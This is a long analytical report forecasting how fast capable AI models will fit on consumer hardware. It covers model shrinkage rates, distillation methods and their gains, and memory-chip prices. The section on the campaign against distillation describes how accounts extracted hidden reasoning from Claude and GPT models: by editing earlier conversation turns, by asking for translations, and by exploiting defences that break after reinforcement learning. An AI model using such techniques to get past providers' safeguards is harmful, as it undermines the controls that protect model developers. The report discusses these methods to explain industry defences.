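Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because each generation used one recipe at several sizes. The average k is 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models, so the compute needed for a given capability falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

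That figure is very uncertain. Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4, Llama 3.1 alone gives 20, and the confidence intervals range from 1 to 50 across the three families. A more direct method in the study's appendix tracks the least compute that any model used to reach each level. It gives factors between 2 and 400, with a median of about 10.

A forum estimate that applies the direct method to models from 2023 to 2025 gives a much larger figure, a 60-fold fall each year. That is a weighted average over many score levels, and the median is 16-fold. The forum author's overall guess is 20-fold, with a plausible range from 2 to 200. The numbers are high partly because the method compares the first model to reach a score with later models that catch up to it. The first model may have used compute wastefully, and later models can learn from its outputs.

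Whichever factor is right, it measures training compute, which doesn't determine file size. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Training a 27B model on a sixth of the usual text cuts compute sixfold, but the file is still 54 GB at 16 bits. Halving the parameters and doubling the text halves the file and leaves compute unchanged. Ho and colleagues also leave distilled models out of their main estimate, though these are among the models home users most often want.

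The price of using a model has fallen at a similar pace. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) used price lists from April 2024 to October 2025 to calculate the cost of running each model through a whole benchmark. For a fixed score, the cost fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The rate varied with difficulty. On GPQA Diamond, the price of the best scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. Epoch AI estimates that earlier prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. The estimates differ partly because Gundlach and colleagues count all the tokens a model uses, and newer reasoning models use many more of them.

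Cheaper chips and competition between providers account for part of the fall in price. To remove those effects, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which any company can host, and divided out the improvement in hardware. The remaining fall in price was a factor of about 3 a year.

| Quantity that falls, for a fixed level of capability | Fall per year | The same rate as a halving time |
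|---|---|---|
| Model size (Densing Law, 2025 version) | 11-fold | 3.5 months |
| Training compute, Epoch AI's estimate | 6-fold | 4.6 months |
| Training compute, forum estimate | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 3 months |
| Price of running a benchmark | 5- to 10-fold | 3.6 to 5.2 months |
| Price, open-weight models, without hardware gains | 3-fold | 7.6 months |

The halving times for price and model size are similar, so they are easy to confuse. But price depends mainly on a model's active parameters, while file size depends on its total parameters. DeepSeek V4 Flash needs about half as much arithmetic per token as Qwen3.6 27B and is cheaper, yet its version for home use is 80.8 GB, about five times as large as Qwen's 15 GB version.

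### Checking the rate against real models

A simpler check needs no reference models. Take the smallest model that had reached some score at one date, find a later and smaller model that reached the same score on the same index version, and calculate:

halving time = months between the releases ÷ log₂(larger size ÷ smaller size)

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B is a good starting point because it was well ahead of other models of its size in August 2025. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* gives its size as 63 GB and its score on version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index as 33. Google's Gemma 4 31B takes up 17 GB at 4 bits and scores 39. *Kimi K2.6, Qwen, and Gemma 4*, by the blogger dsebastien, gives its release date as 2 April 2026, 7.9 months after gpt-oss-120B. Gemma's file is 3.7 times smaller, or 1.9 halvings, so the halving time is 4.2 months.

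Gemma 4 26B A4B, from the same release, takes up 14 GB and scores 31, which gives a halving time of 3.6 months by the same calculation. The target of 33 lies between the scores of the two Gemma models, so the best estimate from this release is about four months. The actual halving time may be shorter, because Qwen3.5 27B had already scored 42 in February at about 15 GB.

The scores in earlier sections give several more pairs. The first three in the table use the mid-2025 version of the index, from Epoch AI's graphics-card study, and the next two use version 4.0. The last relies on K2 Horizon 7B's place on the Progress Index, where it ties with a model that scored 43 on version 4.0.

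| Larger model (score) | Smaller model (score) | Size ratio | Months apart | Halving time in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, September 2024 (26) | Phi 4 14B, December 2024 (28) | 2.3 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled 32B, January 2025 (41) | DeepSeek R1 distilled 8B, May 2025 (42) | 4.0 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| QwQ-32B, March 2025 (48) | gpt-oss-20B, August 2025 (49) | 1.6 | 5.0 | 7.4 |
| gpt-oss-120B, August 2025 (33) | Qwen3.5 27B, February 2026 (42) | 4.2 | 6.7 | 3.2 |
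| gpt-oss-120B, August 2025 (33) | Gemma 4 31B, April 2026 (39) | 3.7 | 7.9 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3.5 27B, February 2026 (42) | K2 Horizon 7B, by November 2026 (about 43) | 3.9 | up to 9 | up to 4.6 |

The six halving times range from about two to seven and a half months, with a median of 3.7 months. That is close to the 3.5 months in the Densing Law paper, even though that paper used other benchmarks, base models and mostly earlier releases.

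The estimated halving time depends heavily on which model a pair starts from. Tunguz compared Qwen3.8 27B with GLM-5.2, which is 28 times its size and came out about two months earlier. That pair implies a halving time of less than two weeks, which is implausible. DeepSeek V4 Flash would be an equally bad starting point, because the far smaller Qwen3.6 27B nearly matched it in the same week. Comparisons like these mainly show that the larger model was big for its score. Starting from the smallest model that had reached the score avoids most of the problem, but the Epoch AI table may not include every candidate.

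Two other biases affect the estimate in opposite directions. When the smaller model in a pair scores well above the larger one, as Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 27B do, an even smaller model would have matched the larger one, so the calculated halving time is too long. But pairs exist only where a small model has already caught up, and leaving out the scores that no small model has reached makes shrinkage look faster than it is.

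Qwen3.6 27B, which scored 46 on version 4.0 of the index in April 2026, may be such a case. No model of half its size has clearly matched it in the seven and a half months since. K2 Horizon 7B probably falls a few points short, though it has had few independent tests. If that counts as a match, the halving time for this score is at most 3.6 months. If it doesn't, the halving time is already more than seven months.

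The two fastest pairs in the table deserve the least weight. Their models came out only three or four months apart, so a one-month delay in either release would change the estimate a lot. The pairs with longer gaps give halving times of about three to five months, though QwQ-32B and possibly Qwen3.6 27B show that halving can take seven months or more. Small models may also gain more than large ones from tuning to the tests, which would make the true halving time somewhat longer than the measured one.

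It is therefore reasonable to forecast that the model size needed for a given score will halve every three to eight months, with a central value of about four and a half. In a year, that size would shrink 16-fold at the fast end, about 6-fold in the middle and a little under 3-fold at the slow end. The range applies to reasoning, coding and tool use. Li's data give no good reason to expect any shrinkage for recall of obscure facts.

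## Judging how much distillation can still add

Model sizes can keep halving every few months only if developers keep fitting more ability into each parameter. One of their main tools is distillation, in which a small model (the student) trains on the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). How much distillation can still add depends on how much more a small student can learn and on whether developers of open-weight models can still get access to good teachers. American companies spent much of 2026 trying to cut off that access.

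### How a student learns from its teacher

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described the best-known form of distillation in 2015. In ordinary training, a language model sees only the token that actually came next in a text. In distillation, it also sees the probability that the teacher gave to every other token. Both models start from a raw score for each token and convert the scores to probabilities:

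probability of a token = e^(its score ÷ T) ÷ sum of e^(score ÷ T) over all tokens

T is the temperature. At T = 1 the formula gives the model's normal probabilities, and a higher T flattens them, so that the unlikely tokens count for more. The student's training then reduces this loss:

loss = (1 − w) × ordinary loss + w × T² × KL divergence from teacher to student

The ordinary loss is low when the student gives the correct token a high probability. The KL divergence, which also measures the damage from quantisation, is zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's at temperature T. The weight w sets how much matching the teacher counts, and the factor T² makes up for the weaker training signal at high temperatures.

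Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and only three tokens are possible:

| Next token | Teacher's score | Student's score | Teacher at T = 1 | Teacher at T = 2 | Student at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 5 | 3 | 87% | 67% | 42% |
| Sydney | 3 | 3 | 12% | 24% | 42% |
| Melbourne | 1 | 1 | 2% | 9% | 16% |

The KL divergence at T = 2 is 0.12, and multiplying by T² gives 0.48. The student's ordinary loss is 0.76, because at T = 1 it gives Canberra a probability of 47%. With w = 0.5, the total loss is 0.62. Training reduces this loss by raising the student's score for Canberra and lowering the other two. The student also learns that Sydney is a more likely mistake than Melbourne.

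This form needs the teacher's full list of probabilities, so a developer can use it only when the teacher is its own model or an open-weight one. The teacher and student normally also need the same token vocabulary, though *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026) proposes a way around this.

The second form needs only the teacher's text. The developer collects the teacher's written answers, preferably with the reasoning that led to them, and trains the student on them like any other text. This works with any model that answers questions over the internet, including closed ones. Its weakness is that the student is trained only on text the teacher wrote, so its training doesn't cover how to continue after making its own mistake halfway through an answer.

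On-policy distillation addresses this by letting the student write first. The teacher reads the student's attempt and works out how probable it would have found each token. *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives the usual loss as the average, over texts the student writes, of:

ln(student's probability of the text ÷ teacher's probability of the text)

In the example, a student that writes "Sydney" gets a penalty of ln(0.47 ÷ 0.12), or about 1.4. If it writes "Canberra", the penalty is −0.6, which counts as a reward. The method hardly penalises a student for failing to try good answers, and it uses a lot of computer memory on long texts. Generating fresh attempts throughout training may also be unnecessary. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) argues that training on a stored batch of the student's own attempts is often better.

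### What distillation has added so far

Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B offers the clearest before-and-after case, because several groups tried to improve the same model within six months. DeepSeek trained it on about 800,000 examples prepared with its large R1 model. A team led from Stanford built s1 with only 1,000 questions and worked solutions from a Google model, then built s1.1 with R1's solutions to the same questions. Alibaba itself made QwQ-32B mainly with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when its answer turns out to be right. The scores are from Epoch AI's table:

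| Model | Main method | GPQA Diamond | Intelligence Index (mid-2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, September 2024 | Starting point | 47 | 26 |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled 32B, January 2025 | 800,000 distilled examples | 62 | 41 |
| s1, January 2025 | 1,000 distilled examples | 59.6 | no score |
| s1.1, February 2025 | 1,000 distilled examples from R1 | 63.6 | no score |
| QwQ-32B, March 2025 | Reinforcement learning | 59 | 48 |

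On a test as short as GPQA Diamond, gaps of three or four points between the four improved models mean little, but their lead of 12 points or more over the starting model is real. A thousand examples can't teach a model much chemistry or physics, so s1's gain suggests that Qwen2.5 32B already had most of the knowledge it needed and learned from the examples to reason at length before answering. The model trained with reinforcement learning scored about as high on GPQA Diamond and seven points higher on the wider index. Much of the gain from distillation was therefore available without a teacher, though using one was far cheaper.

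In May 2025, four months after the 32B distillation, DeepSeek released a distilled version of Qwen3 8B that scored 61 on GPQA Diamond, almost the same at a quarter of the size. But the 8B model started from a much better base. Alibaba's Qwen3 14B had scored 60 a month earlier without DeepSeek's help, and LG's 7.8B model, EXAONE-Deep, had scored 62.6 in March. DeepSeek reported that its distillation added ten points to Qwen3 8B on AIME 2024, but it probably added nothing on GPQA Diamond, since Alibaba reported 63.3 for an 8B model trained by its own full method.

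That figure comes from Alibaba's 2025 technical report on Qwen3, which also contains the best published comparison of distillation with reinforcement learning. The researchers first trained an 8B student on a teacher's written answers. From that starting point, they continued with either reinforcement learning or on-policy distillation:

| Training of the 8B student | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | Computing time (GPU hours) |
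|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's written answers only | 55.0 | 55.6 | not given |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation did better than reinforcement learning with a tenth of the computing time. The comparison leaves out the computing time used to train the teacher, which had already been through reinforcement learning. Distillation mostly transfers gains that earlier training produced in the teacher.

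The evidence for the small models of 2026 is less direct. In October, Anthropic published the scores of student models that it had trained on reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8, one of its large models. According to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, a student trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%. The report gives neither the student's size nor its score before distillation, so the 8.6-point difference measures how much the full reasoning added over the summaries, not the total gain from distillation.

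Developers also use on-policy distillation to combine models. The coding model KAT-Coder-V2 merges five specialised ones, according to *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation*. This is useful for small machines such as laptops, which have room for only one model at a time.

Better data and further training have also added a lot. In his talk *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026), who founded a company that helps people run AI on their own hardware, credits extra training after the first stage for Qwen3.6 27B's progress. That model beat the older Qwen3.5-397B, which is almost 15 times its size, on some coding tests but trailed it on several tests of knowledge and reasoning. This evidence doesn't show how much of the progress came from Alibaba's own reinforcement learning and how much from any distillation, and its developers may have used both on the same skills.

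The results suggest that the first round of reasoning distillation adds the most. It raised Qwen2.5 32B's score on GPQA Diamond by 15 points, while a later round produced no measurable gain on that benchmark for an 8B model that could already reason. Further gains have to come from better teachers or from skills that small models have barely begun to learn. Long tasks with tools are the obvious candidate, since Qwen3.8 27B could finish few of the hardest terminal tasks.

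### What a small student cannot take over

A student can't copy an ability before some teacher has it. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the Chinese company MiniMax, which was distilling from Claude, redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Distillation alone therefore can't eliminate a home machine's lag behind the frontier. The student's developer has to wait for the teacher, collect its answers, train and release, and by then the frontier has usually moved. Reinforcement learning can take a student past its teacher on some skills, but that gain doesn't come from distillation.

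Facts are a harder limit, because they take up parameters. Two studies have estimated how much. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024), in a paper from their series *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented facts and checked how many the models could later retrieve. The capacity came to about 2 bits per parameter. John Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings, which contain no pattern to exploit, so that everything the model could predict had to be memorised. Their estimate was about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model's ceiling is its number of parameters times this capacity:

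| Model | Ceiling at 2 bits per parameter | Ceiling at 3.6 bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 1.0 GB | 1.8 GB |
| 27B | 6.8 GB | 12.2 GB |
| GLM-5.2 (753B) | 188 GB | 339 GB |

A date within the past 200 years takes about 16 bits, so a 4B model at 2 bits per parameter could hold at most 500 million birthdays if it stored nothing else. Real models hold far fewer because the same parameters also have to store grammar, programming and everything else. An obscure fact may also appear only once or twice in the training text, whereas the models of Allen-Zhu and Li were trained on each fact about a thousand times. Models rounded to fit home hardware can also lose capacity. In the same study, rounding a full model's parameters to 8 bits did no harm, but rounding to 4 bits cut its capacity by more than half.

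The ceilings are more useful for comparing models than for predicting scores. A 4B model has about a seventh of a 27B model's capacity for facts. A better teacher can't increase that capacity, because distillation can only change which facts the student keeps. Based on the relationship Li measured between size and recall, a 4B model should score about 12 points below a 27B model on obscure facts, regardless of the teacher.

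Student models also learn a teacher's style more easily than its abilities. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Arnav Gudibande, Eric Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models of 1.5B to 13B parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters at first judged the models' answers about as good as ChatGPT's. More targeted tests showed that the models had learned its confident, well-organised style but had closed little or none of the gap on tasks that the training answers did not cover well.

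Models distilled in 2023 learned mostly from finished answers, and the GPQA gains of 2025 show that training on written reasoning transfers more than style. But a distilled 7B model on a laptop can still sound exactly like the large model it learned from, so reading a few of its answers is a poor way to judge it. Testers should choose tasks with answers that can be checked.

### The campaign against distillation

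The terms of service of the leading American AI companies forbid outsiders to distil their models, and in 2026 the companies began to enforce this more seriously. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said DeepSeek's accounts had asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade work against a list of criteria. The grading tasks come close to on-policy distillation from a closed model, with Claude giving grades where an open teacher would give probabilities.

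The main defence is to hide the reasoning, since that is what distillers most want. According to 许, Anthropic made three changes:

- Accounts opened after 31 August 2026 cannot edit the earlier part of a conversation with Claude, which had been a way of coaxing out its hidden reasoning.
- A two-stage filter blocks requests that try to extract the reasoning, for instance by asking for a translation of it. It wrongly blocks fewer than one legitimate request in a thousand.
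- Accounts that keep trying get tighter usage limits and pay for the blocked requests.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates from early evidence that distillers now collect 90 to 99% less data. The company also gave up what it called meaningful revenue from trillions of tokens, which shows how large the trade had been.

OpenAI followed in November with similar measures. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that, in the company's tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI also found that student models trained on exact reasoning did better at coding and defensive security work than those trained on summaries, even after a little reinforcement learning.

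*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) points out that most evaluations of a defence test the student straight after distillation, though a real developer would go on training it. Some defences that had looked effective failed once the student was also trained with reinforcement learning. Data that anyone could easily get from closed models improved students' reasoning as much as the full hidden reasoning did. This conflicts with OpenAI's result. The amount of further training may explain the difference, since OpenAI describes its own as lightweight. Both companies also have a commercial interest in showing that their protections work. The defences probably do more to raise the cost of distillation than to prevent it.

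Governments have done less. In a joint September advisory, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) recommend that American companies watch for suspicious accounts, share what they find and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reported in mid-October that the government had not put the Chinese developers on the Entity List, its trade blacklist. In November, Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act.

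### How much open models depend on American teachers

The three agencies call distillation the "critical core" of development at six Chinese companies, including Alibaba. They say Alibaba distilled Claude models and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve skills such as software engineering. House Homeland Security Committee et al. (2026) reached a similar conclusion in November, finding that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models. China's commerce ministry called the advisory groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American companies (Chen and Li, 2026). Anthropic agrees that American companies use it, and says that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller ones.

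The agencies' evidence shows that distillation took place on a large scale, but not how much of any model's score came from it. The advisory lists the American models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which weren't released until August 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, because the original R1 came out more than six months before either model and can't have been distilled from them.

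The volume of data also leaves the question open. The agencies refer to billions of tokens, and even ten billion would be less than a thousandth of the 15 trillion that Meta used to train Llama 3. But s1 gained more than 12 points from a thousand examples, so a small amount of the right text can matter a lot.

The best evidence that Chinese companies depend on distilling American models comes from people close to those companies. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI, the developer of the GLM models, missed its November date for GLM-5.5, partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective, according to a person familiar with the matter. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, reports that Moonshot's work had also slowed and that it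 had switched to Google's and Meta's models as teachers. These sources have little reason to exaggerate the companies' reliance on American models, but they are anonymous, and the delays they describe are only months long. New American limits on renting computing power abroad, in force since 19 November, affected the same companies at the same time, so any slowdown in 2027 will have at least two causes.

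On 23 November, while the safeguards were tightening, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. It attributed the improvement to a new design. The shrinkage forecast requires models to improve without growing, as this one did. If open models do depend mainly on American teacher models, their gap to the frontier, about four months in 2026, should widen noticeably during 2027.

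Losing American models as teachers matters less for models that run on ordinary laptops than for the best open models. A developer who wants a laptop model as good as Qwen3.8 27B does not need to distill from Claude or GPT, because the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro scores far above that level. Anyone can download Kimi's parameters and read off its full probabilities, so every form of distillation is possible. Alibaba can also use its own larger models as teachers.

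The restrictions are more likely to delay the next generation of large open models. Moonshot's Kimi K4 could slip to around mid-2027 if the company loses all its overseas computing power. That would lengthen the wait for home models that match the late-2026 frontier, but barely change the wait for a laptop version of Qwen3.8 27B. Three to eight months for each halving still looks right for the laptop version, though progress could fall further outside that range on the slow side than on the fast side, because small models have already had the easiest gain from learning to reason.

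## Projecting the memory and bandwidth of consumer machines

Ordinary laptops can also catch up by gaining memory, but this is much slower than models shrinking. If the model size needed for a given score halves every four and a half months, doubling the memory free for a model brings the catch-up date forward by the same amount. The last doubling of the basic MacBook Air's memory took more than eight years. A shortage of memory chips has made the next doubling more expensive and its date harder to predict.

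### How fast memory and bandwidth have grown

The table compares five product lines, using the formula:

annual growth = (latest ÷ first)^(1 ÷ years between them) − 1

The memory of the top card in GeForce, Nvidia's line for gamers, grew from 24 GB in 2020 to 32 GB in 2025, or about 6% a year ((32 ÷ 24)^(1/5) − 1). The figures come from the manufacturers' specifications, except for the iPhone, whose memory Apple does not publish.

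| Machine | First | Latest | Memory growth per year | Bandwidth growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top GeForce card | 2020: 24 GB, 936 GB/s | 2025: 32 GB, 1,792 GB/s | 6% | 14% |
| Top MacBook Pro | 2023: 128 GB, 400 GB/s | 2026: 128 GB, 614 GB/s | 0% | 15% |
| Top Mac Studio (small desktop) | 2022: 128 GB, 800 GB/s | 2025: 512 GB, 819 GB/s | 59% | 1% |
| iPhone Pro | 2020: 6 GB, 34 GB/s | 2025: 12 GB, 77 GB/s | 15% | 18% |
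| Basic MacBook Air | 2016: 8 GB, 26 GB/s | 2026: 16 GB, 153 GB/s | 7% | 20% |

Memory grows in jumps, so an annual growth rate depends a lot on the years it covers. The RTX 4090 of 2022 had the same 24 GB as the RTX 3090 of 2020, and all the growth came with the RTX 5090. The top MacBook Pro went from 64 GB in 2021 to 128 GB in late 2023 and then stopped. Bandwidth has risen more steadily, at 14 to 20% a year in four of the five lines, because each new generation of chips usually comes with a faster type of memory.

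Saad-Falcon and colleagues describe a drastic rise in the memory of local AI chips over the past decade and attribute part of it to unified memory. That part was a one-time gain. Once a laptop's graphics unit could use main memory, its limit rose from the capacity of a graphics card to that of the whole machine. Small PCs made the same jump in 2025, when AMD's Ryzen AI Max chip and Nvidia's DGX Spark brought 128 GB of unified memory to desktops, with bandwidths of 256 and 273 GB per second. The next doubling will have to come from more memory chips or denser ones, because no similar change is left to make.

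The record also includes a step backwards. In March 2026 Apple took the 512 GB version of the Mac Studio off sale.

### What people own

Most people own computers with less memory than the machines on sale would suggest. Valve, which runs the Steam game store, surveys its users' computers every month. In late 2025, about four in ten had 16 GB of main memory and nearly as many had 32 GB. The most common amount of graphics card memory was 8 GB, found in about a third of the machines, and well under 1% had an RTX 5090. The survey is voluntary and covers people who play PC games, so it probably overstates what the general public has.

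Gamers' machines with 32 GB of main memory are a borderline case. Qwen3.8 27B fits, since the 17 GB copy leaves room for everything else. But main memory on a recent desktop delivers only about 90 GB per second, so the model could write at most about five tokens a second.

New machines also take years to replace old ones, and the shortage is slowing this down. TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026) reports a December forecast by the market research firm IDC that manufacturers will ship 255 million PCs in 2026, 13.9% fewer than in 2025, and 227 million in 2027. Microsoft counts more than 1.4 billion devices running Windows. Replacing that many would take just under five years at the 2025 rate of about 296 million a year, and more than six at the 2027 rate. This is a rough calculation, since the shipments include Macs. Even if ordinary laptops got more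 memory in 2029, most people would still own an older one in 2030.

### Why data centres outbid laptops for memory

A model runs from dynamic random-access memory, or DRAM. Laptops, phones, graphics cards and servers use different types of DRAM, but the same few companies, chiefly Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, make all the types on silicon discs called wafers. When a company uses more wafers for one type, it has fewer left for the others.

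AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks several DRAM chips on top of each other. Micron said in 2024 that a gigabyte of HBM took about three times as many wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, so each gigabyte that goes into a data centre's AI chip displaces about three that could have gone into laptops. Data centres also need large amounts of ordinary server memory. TrendForce, a Taiwanese firm that tracks chip prices, said in its outlook for the first quarter of 2026 that manufacturers were moving their advanced production lines and new capacity to server memory and HBM, which significantly limited supply for everything else.

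Cloud companies can pay far more than laptop makers can. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated in August that the largest ones would raise their capital spending by 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027, and that the share going to memory and flash storage would rise from 47% in 2026 to 68% in 2027. Their spending on memory and flash would then more than double in 2027 (1.5 × 68 ÷ 47 ≈ 2.2). Morgan Stanley's September forecast was somewhat lower, with memory taking over half of a $1.2 trillion total, according to a headline listed by the Chinese business news site 第一财经 in *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026).

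According to IDC, AI customers have secured about half of the available memory production capacity through long-term agreements and orders. PC makers without such agreements have to compete for the rest. *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027* (Han, 2026) reported in September that the supply gap would widen in 2027 as manufacturers signed more of these agreements. The article cites the general manager of Team Group, which buys chips from the large manufacturers to make memory modules for PCs.

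### What memory costs in December 2026

*RAM Prices in 2027* (Pritchard, 2026) put the average American price of a 32 GB kit of DDR5, the usual memory for new desktops, at about $675 in late November and rising. A similar kit cost around $100 in mid-2025. The price per gigabyte has gone from about $3 to $21, so an extra 16 GB would cost about $340 at retail prices. Laptop makers buy under contract and pay different prices, but they face the same trend.

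Contract prices rose fastest early in the year. TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026) forecast in February that prices for conventional DRAM, meaning everything except HBM, would rise by 90 to 95% in the first quarter, up from an earlier forecast of 55 to 60%, and that PC memory prices would at least double. Average DRAM prices then rose another 47% in the second quarter, according to IDC. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reported a TrendForce forecast that price increases would slow to between 10 and 15% in the fourth quarter.

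Multiplying these together (1.9 × 1.47 × 1.1) gives December prices at least three times their level at the end of 2025, before counting the third quarter. The result is approximate because the figures mix two firms' measures.

Manufacturers have responded mainly by giving up on cheap products. IDC expects sales of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027, and describes PC makers as "decapitating" the low end of their market. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026) gives IDC's forecast that the average phone will cost $682 in 2027, up 16.5%. IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026) reports that PC shipments fell 20.1% in the third quarter because shops had stocked up earlier in the year to get ahead of price rises. The leftover stock could bring temporary discounts, but IDC does not expect prices close to those of a year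 before.

Manufacturers still sell laptops with 8 GB of memory, though these seemed likely to disappear in 2024, when Microsoft required 16 GB for its Copilot+ PCs and Apple raised the basic MacBook Air to 16 GB. In March 2026 Apple launched the MacBook Neo with 8 GB for $599. TrendForce listed possible cuts to notebook specifications among the reasons for slower growth in memory demand in early 2026. Reducing the memory is the easiest way to keep a laptop's price from rising when memory becomes expensive.

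### The stalled graphics cards

A graphics card's memory depends on how many chips fit around its processor and how much each chip holds. The RTX 5080 has eight 2 GB chips, for a total of 16 GB, and the RTX 5090 has sixteen, for 32 GB. Using the 3 GB chips that now exist would raise those totals to 24 and 48 GB without a new processor. Nvidia already uses them in a workstation card with 96 GB.

Nvidia was expected to put the 3 GB chips into a mid-generation update, the RTX 50 Super. *Nvidia may have RTX 5000 Super GPUs ready* (TechSpot, 2026) repeated a July report that Nvidia had told a card maker it could not release its finished card. A 3 GB chip reportedly cost $60 to $70 (Khan, 2026, *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 50 SUPER GPUs Have Reportedly Arrived At AIBs*), two to three times the price of a 2 GB chip (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia RTX 50 Super GPUs are reportedly ready, but stuck in limbo*). At those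 prices, the eight chips for a 24 GB card would cost $480 to $560, roughly $240 to $370 more than the chips for a 16 GB card. In November, *Goodbye, 24GB RTX 5080?* (Lilly, 2026) reported that Nvidia had dropped the 24 GB card and gone back to making the 16 GB model.

All of this comes from unnamed industry sources, as does the timing of the next generation. TechRadar's *Nvidia's RTX 6000 GPUs rumored for 2028, not next year* (2026) reports a rumour from Kopite7kimi, a well-known leaker, that Nvidia has postponed the cards from 2027 to 2028. Nvidia has announced nothing. If the rumour is right, the top gaming card will still have 32 GB of memory at the end of 2027, an increase of only 4% a year since 2020.

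Cheaper cards are also getting scarcer. PC Partner, which owns the Zotac and Inno3D brands, sold fewer cards in the first half of 2026, according to TechSpot's *PC Partner warns entry-level GPU shortages will get worse* (2026). Its average price rose 10.7% and its profit more than doubled, so it has little reason to return quickly to making cheaper cards.

The slowdown hardly affects the forecast, because its target, Qwen3.8 27B, is fixed.

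### When the shortage might end

TrendForce gives the earliest date of the main forecasts. It published two scenarios on 27 November, which the Japanese site すまほん!! describes in *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026). In the central scenario, price rises shrink through 2027 and may stop in the second half of the year, then prices fall across all products from the first quarter of 2028. In the other scenario, server makers cut their orders, companies along the supply chain run down their stocks, and conventional DRAM prices start to fall in the last quarter of 2027.

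The central scenario assumes that manufacturers will keep expanding output strongly from 2026 to 2028 and that growth in server shipments will slow in 2028, as TrendForce currently predicts. The first assumption is fairly safe because the expansion is under way. The second depends on how long the AI companies keep building, which is much harder to predict. In July, TrendForce still expected prices to keep climbing through 2027, but it changed its mind within four months because some Chinese cloud companies reduced their 2027 orders and buyers grew more cautious about American data centre policy, Nvidia's financing of smaller cloud companies and export controls. However, North American cloud companies quickly bought most of the server memory that the Chinese companies gave up, so the cuts have hardly reduced total demand so far.

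These are forecasts of contract prices. GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026) points out that prices still go up when the increases get smaller, so a laptop maker could pay more at every contract renewal through mid-2027. TrendForce's quarterly estimates from mid-November add up to a further rise of 8 to 31% over 2027.

The same article reports that contract prices for flash storage could start falling sooner, in the first quarter of 2027. People who keep a mixture-of-experts model's experts on disk could then see their hardware become cheaper a year before anyone else's, although slow disk reads would still limit them.

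IDC doesn't expect the memory shortage to ease for PC buyers until the second half of 2028. It bases this forecast on when the three large manufacturers and the Chinese company CXMT will open new capacity. It also expects much of the new output to go to AI and server customers first, because they pay better. In July, IDC still expected the shortage to ease in early 2028, as the Chinese trade site CBINEWS reported in *IDC* (2026). Hunt (2026) reports in *The cheap PC is becoming an endangered species* that IDC doesn't expect PC sales to rebound even if demand for AI cools.

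The two forecasts are closer than their dates suggest, because TrendForce is predicting when large buyers will start to pay less, and IDC when shoppers will notice lower prices. If contract prices start falling in early 2028 and laptop makers first have to sell the machines they built with expensive memory, retail prices would fall around the middle of the year or later.

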